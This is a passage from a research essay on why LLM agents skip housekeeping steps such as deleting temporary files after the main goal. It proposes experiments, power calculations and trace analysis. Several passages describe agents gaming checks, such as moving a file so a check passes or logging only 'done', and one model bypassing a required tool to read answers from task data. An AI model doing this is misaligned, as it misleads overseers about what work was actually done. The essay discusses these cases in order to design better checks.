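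The larger omissions seem to come more from trouble with planning than from forgetting. Step-by-step delivery helped the smallest model most, which Schabert and Peters attribute to its difficulty in working out a procedure from a long text. Similarly, agents in the patient cases did far better once they had a verified route. The planning explanation is tentative because the server changed several things at once. It gave the model shorter instructions, prevented it from looking ahead, and added guidance on how to carry out each step.

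Step-by-step delivery also changes what counts as a postcompletion error. If the database agent stops after the test without asking for the next step, it has never seen the instruction to delete the copy. The copy is still there, but the omission doesn't count as a postcompletion error because the agent didn't know about the step.

### Advising the agent or enforcing the step

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compares software that only tells an agent what to do next with software that prevents it from doing anything else. A user gave an agent a project plan and then asked for the steps out of order, sometimes cancelling a step or mentioning one that was already finished. The agent had to do each step once, when the user asked for it and the steps it depended on were complete.

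The table shows how often Qwen3-235B, without extended reasoning, got through a whole project without an error.

| Help the agent received | Projects without an error |
|---|---|
| Only the plan and the conversation | 38% |
| An accurate checklist, shown at every turn | 55% |
| A direct instruction for the current request | 84% |
| The same instruction, plus software that refused invalid actions | 98% |

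The checklist is like a permanent cue, and the direct instruction is like one that appears when needed. In one run, the agent wrote that a step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", then repeated the step. Agents without extended reasoning did better when they kept their own record of finished steps than when they saw the accurate checklist, even though nothing verified their record.

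The gain from 84% to 98% is less relevant to housekeeping because the software could block a wrong action but couldn't make the agent perform a missing one. Enforcement mainly prevented repeated, cancelled or premature steps. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a program with no memory that attempted every step the user mentioned would score 100% if the software's record was accurate. A high score with enforcement therefore doesn't show that the agent remembers what remains to be done.

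A stop check partly gets around this limit. The agent still chooses what to do next, but the software blocks it from ending the run while the copy is on the disk, unless it has reached the harness's cap.

Enforcement helped less when the software had to make a difficult judgement. On *PM-Bench*, the simulated week of delayed tasks, the software had to decide from free text whether a task was due. Showing the agent a record worked as well as enforcement or better, and a smaller Qwen model did worse with enforcement than with the conversation alone. On a set of airline customer-service tasks, by contrast, enforcing the written policy raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. It made no difference to the smaller model, which rarely broke the policy without enforcement.

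Software can easily check whether a file exists, so a check for the temporary copy should be reliable. Deciding whether a log entry has enough information for the next engineer takes judgement, so a reminder may be safer there than a rule that blocks the agent.

### What the remedies cost

In Schabert and Peters' trials, step-by-step delivery made each run 2.1 to 2.9 times as expensive, mainly because the harness sent the conversation so far to the model again at every step. Caching, which they didn't use, would reduce this cost. Step-by-step delivery also lowered the overall accuracy of the three larger models by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points.

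The agents also lost some flexibility. In two procedures with many branches, the share of runs that both followed the procedure and gave the right answer fell by 14 and 22 points, averaged across the models. Schabert and Peters attribute this to the agents' inability to look ahead. But in a procedure that agents had mostly ignored when they had the whole text, the same share rose by 40 points.

An agent that follows a procedure closely will also follow any mistakes in it. One warehouse procedure, which Schabert and Peters left out of their main results, included a faulty barcode-checking tool that disagreed with the benchmark's answer key in 62 of 150 cases. When DeepSeek received one step at a time, it followed the tool and got 45% of the tasks right. With the whole procedure in its prompt, it bypassed the tool, read the barcode result directly from the task data, and got 57% right, although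 bypassing tools is a bad habit in an agent that is supposed to carry out checks. Schabert and Peters compare the trade-off to research on human organisations, where strict checklists make work more consistent but make workers less likely to catch errors in the checklist.

A stop check can be wrong in a more dangerous way when the database upgrade fails and the agent rightly stops to ask for help. A script that tests only whether the temporary copy is gone would push the agent to delete the data it needs for recovery. The check should require the deletion only after confirming that the upgrade worked.

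Agents can also pass a check without doing the work it is meant to verify. If the script checks only one folder for the copy, the agent can pass by moving the file elsewhere, and if the log must contain an entry, one that reads "done" is enough. In Schabert and Peters' trials, the server released the next step once the model had reported a result, but a report doesn't prove that the model did the work. The software that Zhang and colleagues built is stricter, because it marks a step as finished only when it has a valid receipt for the action, whatever the agent writes.

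A check that helps one model may be unnecessary for the next. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that the assumptions built into a harness about what a model can't do go out of date as models improve. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its newer models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. If those evaluations scored only whether the code worked, they wouldn't have detected an increase in leftover files. Before removing a clean-up instruction, a developer should measure how often the agent cleans up without it.

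## Experiments that would tell the causes apart

None of the studies described so far gave agents the same housekeeping step both before and after the main goal. The experiment proposed here would do that. Nobody appears to have run it, but it combines methods from existing studies of people and language models.

### The marks of the human error

Research on people suggests five things to look for in agents:

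1. People leave out a postcompletion step more often than comparable steps elsewhere.
2. They leave it out more often when they have more to hold in mind.
3. They leave it out more often after an interruption just before the step than after an earlier one.
4. A noticeable cue at the right moment prevents most of the omissions.
5. The omissions disappear when the step comes before the goal.

An agent that showed all five marks would be behaving as people do, even if the mechanism were different. Some marks are more informative than others. A well-timed cue should help with almost any kind of forgetting. Interruptions are more selective, but they also cause errors in the middle of a procedure. On the doughnut machine, Li and colleagues found that interruptions did not make people forget the last four Selector buttons more often. People forgot them 3.2% of the time right after an interruption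 and 4.0% of the time without one. An interruption therefore seems to harm steps that the previous step normally brings to mind.

The most important comparison is between positions, because it alone tests whether reaching the goal matters.

### One deletion, two procedures

The database upgrade needs a small change to serve as an experiment, because an agent that couldn't see the test result would currently be right to keep the temporary copy. In the experiment, the upgrade command reads its data from the temporary copy, and the operator tells the agent that a separate backup exists. The agent can then safely delete the copy once the upgrade command has finished, whatever the test shows.

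| Step | Deletion after the goal | Deletion before the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Export the customer data to a temporary file | Export the customer data to a temporary file |
| 2 | Upgrade the database | Upgrade the database |
| 3 | Reopen the database to users | Record the change in the log |
| 4 | Run the test | Run the test |
| 5 | Delete the temporary file | Delete the temporary file |
| 6 | Record the change in the log | Reopen the database to users |

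The main goal is a tested database that people can use. The agent reaches it at step 4 in one version and at step 6 in the other. In both, the deletion is the fifth step and comes right after the test, with about the same amount of text before it. (Reopening a database before testing it would be unwise with real customers, but this one is simulated.)

The experimenter also varies the completion signal. In half of the runs of each version, the test command returns "all checks passed", and in the other half it returns a notice of the same length that the operator has received the results. This separates reaching the goal from seeing a sign of success, because some agents reach the goal without confirmation and others see that the test has passed while the database is still closed.

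In the version where the deletion comes before the goal, the experimenter has to count agents that stop after the test separately from those that reopen the database without deleting the file, because only the second group skipped the deletion alone.

Hiding a signal can also change how well agents do the main task. When Chen and colleagues let their household agents see whether each action had worked, the agents completed more tasks, but some still failed to report the result correctly. To avoid this, the harness can save the prompt and the database just before the test result arrives, then continue from that point with each version of the message, so the runs are identical up to that moment. This also works for interruptions and reminders that come after the test, but not for changes to the instructions or the order of steps.

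### Further variations

**Load.** The agent keeps a running total of figures in the command outputs and reports it in its closing message. In the comparison runs, it sees the same figures but reports only the last one, so the amount of text is equal. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) uses a similar task, in which an agent tracks several account balances through a series of operations.

To test interruption, the experimenter sends the agent an unrelated request, either with the test result or two steps earlier. The agent answers through a messaging tool, because an ordinary reply would end the run. As in Zhang and colleagues' overloaded tasks, the request follows the original message, whose wording doesn't change.

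**Reminder.** The harness adds a line to the test result asking whether any required steps remain. The line doesn't mention the file. In comparison runs, the harness adds an irrelevant line of the same length.

**Wording.** The instruction is either "delete the temporary file" or "you must delete the temporary file". Another version adds that the operator can recover deleted files for 30 days, which should make an agent that is reluctant to do anything irreversible more willing to delete the file.

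**Training.** An experimenter who can train the model makes two copies. The first earns a reward for the main result minus a small penalty per command, on procedures unrelated to databases. The second also earns a reward for housekeeping. The useful comparison is between the first copy and the model before training. Comparing only the two copies would reveal little, because rewarding a step should make it more common whatever caused the model to omit it.

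### Separating distance from completion

The last step of a procedure is usually also the furthest from the instructions, and that distance alone could produce the difference the experiment is meant to detect. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), a coding agent's odds of following a given instruction fell by about 5.6% on average with each further function it wrote in a session. At that rate, writing about 20 functions would raise an omission rate from 3% to about 9%, even if completing the goal had no effect. This is only a rough estimate because the decline was not steady.

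Swapping the log entry and the reopening keeps the deletion at the same distance from its instruction in both versions. To measure the effect of that distance, the experimenter adds filler work between the instructions and the export, which moves the deletion further from its instruction but no further from the goal. The filler should resemble the rest of the job, so that the model has to process it, but it must not mention the temporary file.

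An experiment can also shorten the context without reducing the work. In one condition of *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, the agent performs the same number of operations over the same number of turns, but the harness shortens the earlier history and carries forward only the current state. To apply this to the database upgrade, the harness would have to keep the instruction to delete the file in the shortened prompt.

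The log entry gives a second comparison, since it comes third in one version and sixth in the other. Its distance from the instructions changes along with its position, so interpreting the result requires knowing how much the filler matters.

### Testing whether the agent knows the step

An omission is a slip only if the agent knew that the step was required. *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models' knowledge of procedures separately from their ability to carry them out, using 6,885 procedures from the how-to website wikiHow. In one task, a model saw every step except the last and chose the missing one from four options. The best of 14 model configurations was right 78.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

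In another task, Rahmani and colleagues removed a step from any position in a procedure and had models recover it. The same model, Gemini 3 Flash, recovered 77.0% of first steps, 81.5% of middle steps and 74.8% of last steps. A much smaller model, Qwen3 4B, did best on first steps. The researchers found no general advantage for either end of a procedure.

These results are weak evidence about housekeeping. While preparing the procedures, Rahmani and colleagues had GPT-4.1 remove every step that was not strictly necessary for the task, which probably removed many postcompletion steps. Under their standard for judging whole plans, cleaning up after making a fruit dip also counts as a harmless extra. And a model that knows how such procedures usually end may still not know what its operator asked for.

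The database experiment should therefore test whether the agent knows the actual instruction. After the test result arrives, the harness copies the run and asks the agent in the copy which required steps remain. The original run continues without the question, since the question would act as a reminder. The question should be open-ended, because a list of options would reveal the answer. If the agent names the deletion in the copy but skips it in the original, that is good evidence that it could still retrieve the instruction when the step was due.

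In *TriggerBench*, Zhang and colleagues also checked that the trigger alone did not produce the reminder they were testing for. The equivalent check here is to run the procedure without the line about deleting the file. If agents delete it anyway, they have a general habit of cleaning up, and the other conditions would provide little evidence about the instruction's influence.

### Scoring the result

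Experimenters should score each run by checking the disk, the log and the database afterward, because the agent's own report would mix failures to do the work with failures to report it correctly. In tests by Chen and colleagues, two models reached the goal state in almost the same share of runs (40.4% and 39.9%), but one both reached it and reported it correctly in 37.1% of runs, and the other in only 17.4%.

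The experimenter should also look for unwanted deletions. Pysklo and colleagues do this by comparing the state before and after each run and failing any run with a change the task doesn't explain. Adding a second temporary file that belongs to another job, and including some runs in which the operator asks the agent to keep the export, would help to catch agents that delete everything. The trace is still needed to identify agents that tried to delete the file and failed.

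Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against making runs more consistent by having the model always pick its most likely next token, because this changes the behaviour under study. If a model skips the deletion 20% of the time, always picking the likelier option could reduce the omission rate to zero. When a model acts without reasoning first, researchers can read the 20% directly from its next-token probabilities, without hundreds of runs.

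### How many runs it would take

Experiments could reasonably aim to distinguish an omission rate of 9% from one of 3%. Uninterrupted people forgot the last step about 9% of the time in both the Phaser game and the doughnut experiment. Li and colleagues counted an error as systematic only if it occurred on at least 5% of opportunities, a threshold that falls between the two rates.

The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*) with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For two rates *a* and *b* with average *p*, the number of independent runs in each condition is

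n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (a − b)²

With a = 0.09, b = 0.03 and p = 0.06, this gives

n = (0.658 + 0.280)² ÷ 0.06² ≈ 245

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the same kind of approximation. Detecting an effect as large as the one interruptions had on people, a rise from 8.6% to 29.8%, would take only about 53 runs per condition. Checking whether the effect of the signal depends on the position of the goal would take more, about 370 runs per condition if the rate were 9% in one of the four main conditions and 3% in the other three.

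These numbers count only runs in which the step came due. If 60% of runs reach a tested database, the experimenter has to start about 409 runs to get 245 that count. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses a suitable two-part analysis, in which the first part covers whether each run succeeded and the second covers the scores of the successful runs. The main task should also be easy enough that nearly every run succeeds. Otherwise a condition such as extra load could change which runs the experimenter compares, as well as how agents behave in them.

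Runs of the same task are not independent, since some tasks are simply harder than others. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures this as the share of variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. With *m* runs per task, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports ICCs of 0.30 to 0.77 for two models answering questions from GAIA, a test of general assistants. The table applies those values to the database experiment.

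| Runs per task | ICC | Runs per condition | Different tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any | 245 | 245 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 319 | 160 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 434 | 217 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 907 | 91 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 1,943 | 195 |

The ICC for omissions could be quite different. True lapses should give a fairly low ICC because they occur on some runs of a task and not others. But even a low ICC reduces the effective sample size when many runs share a task. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in model judgements, an ICC of 0.066 reduced 8,387 scores to the equivalent of about 870 independent ones.

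For a fixed number of runs, more tasks are better than more repeats of each task. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, when tasks differ fairly strongly, 100 tasks run four times each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks run 40 times each. The experiment therefore needs many procedures besides the database upgrade, such as shutting down a rented server or restoring a calendar setting. Using the same procedures in every condition would reduce the numbers in the table, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out. In one example from Miller, this pairing cuts the variance of the comparison by a third.

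### What each cause predicts

For each cause, the table shows how each change should affect the number of runs in which the agent skips the deletion if that cause alone is responsible.

| Change | Instruction loses influence | Learned ending | Outcome-only reward | Decision against the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion before the goal instead of after | No change | Fewer | No change | No change |
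| Test result hidden | No change | Fewer | No change | More |
| Filler work added | More | No change | No change | No change |
| Heavier load, same amount of text | More | No change | No change | No change |
| Interruption just before the step instead of earlier | No change | Fewer | No change | No change |
| General reminder after the test | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | No change |
| "Must" instead of plain wording | Fewer | No change | No change | Fewer |
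| Deleted files recoverable | No change | No change | No change | Fewer |
| Training that doesn't reward the step | No change | No change | More | No change |

Some of these predictions are more certain than others. If agents have learned to end the task at a certain point, that tendency should be weaker while the database is still closed, because the job looks less finished. But if a passing test alone triggers the final message, moving the goal won't help.

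People are more likely to skip a final step when they are interrupted just before it, and none of the four causes predicts this pattern in agents. If a learned ending were responsible, the interruption should help an agent, because the test result would no longer be the last thing in its prompt. If the interruption instead made agents skip the deletion more often, that would suggest that the test result normally cues it.

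Each cause has a result that would defeat it as the main explanation for the models and steps tested:

- If adding a lot of filler doesn't increase omissions, the instruction isn't losing influence as text accumulates.
- If agents skip the deletion just as often when the test result is hidden, the completion signal isn't triggering the ending.
- If a model skips the step as often before outcome-only training as after it, that training isn't the cause. This result says nothing about rewards used in the model's earlier training, which an outside experimenter usually can't examine.
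- If neither the stronger wording nor recoverable files make a difference, and agents delete the file when a general reminder arrives, they haven't decided against it.

If outcome-only training teaches the model to stop once it sees the test result, the copy trained that way should skip more deletions than the original model, and hiding the test result should remove most of the increase.

It is difficult to show that an intervention made no difference. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a change of wording appeared to improve one model's results as a coding agent by 27.6 points. The experiment could reliably detect only effects of at least 34.9 points for that model, so it could neither confirm nor rule out the improvement. To rule out a cause, an experiment must show that the whole range of plausible differences is small. If both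 conditions had an omission rate of 9%, ruling out a difference of more than three percentage points would take about 700 independent runs per condition.

### Using traces that already exist

An easier first step would be to label each required step in existing traces as due before or after the main goal. The labels would suggest whether agents skip later steps more often, how much this depends on run length, and whether omissions cluster after a passing test. This couldn't replace the experiment, because nobody varied the signal or the position of the step in those runs.

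In a promising case from *Bank-World* (2026), a test of agents on banking work, the agent had to arrange verification of the beneficiary after putting a hold on funds. Sol, an OpenAI model, did this in all eight attempts, Gemini in two, and Opus and Grok in one each. The verification was a postcompletion step if the main goal was to stop the money from moving, but part of the main work if the goal was to resolve the payment.

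When an agent leaves out a step in seven of eight attempts, it also seems more likely that it didn't know the step or didn't treat it as required than that it had a lapse. Sol's omissions were more intermittent in another case, where it received amended instructions in all eight attempts but updated all the required records in only four.

Existing automatic checks would need changes before they could provide the labels. One check by Bi and colleagues flags agents that keep acting after giving their final answer. An agent that told the user the upgrade had worked and then deleted the temporary file would fail this check, even though it had done its housekeeping. The tool in *Willful Disobedience* detects missing final checks. It marked down an airline agent for not looking up a reservation again after cancelling it, in a run that had otherwise passed. But that step came from a plan the tool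 had generated, so it isn't clear that anyone had required it.

#### Which runs reach the last step

Selection is the harder problem because only successful runs reach the steps after the goal. Suppose 50 runs are on easy tasks and 50 are on hard ones. Agents skip any housekeeping step 5% of the time on easy tasks and 20% of the time on hard ones, wherever the step comes in the procedure. All the easy runs reach the goal, but only ten of the hard ones do.

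An early step comes due in all 100 runs, and agents skip it 12.5% of the time on average. A late step comes due in 60 runs, and they skip it 7.5% of the time. Late steps appear less likely to be skipped, even though position makes no difference.

Comparing early and late steps only within the 60 successful runs would fix this example, but it can introduce the opposite bias. If skipping an early check often makes the upgrade fail, most runs that skipped it drop out of the sample. Agents then appear to skip the early check less often than they do, which makes the late step look worse by comparison. To avoid this, the early step has to be one that doesn't affect success, such as writing a log entry before the upgrade.

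The choice of tasks creates a similar problem, because benchmark designers tend to score steps that affect the main result and may leave housekeeping out or make it optional, as with the loaned walker. Someone labelling traces should therefore work from the original instructions and decide what the main goal was before seeing how the run ended.
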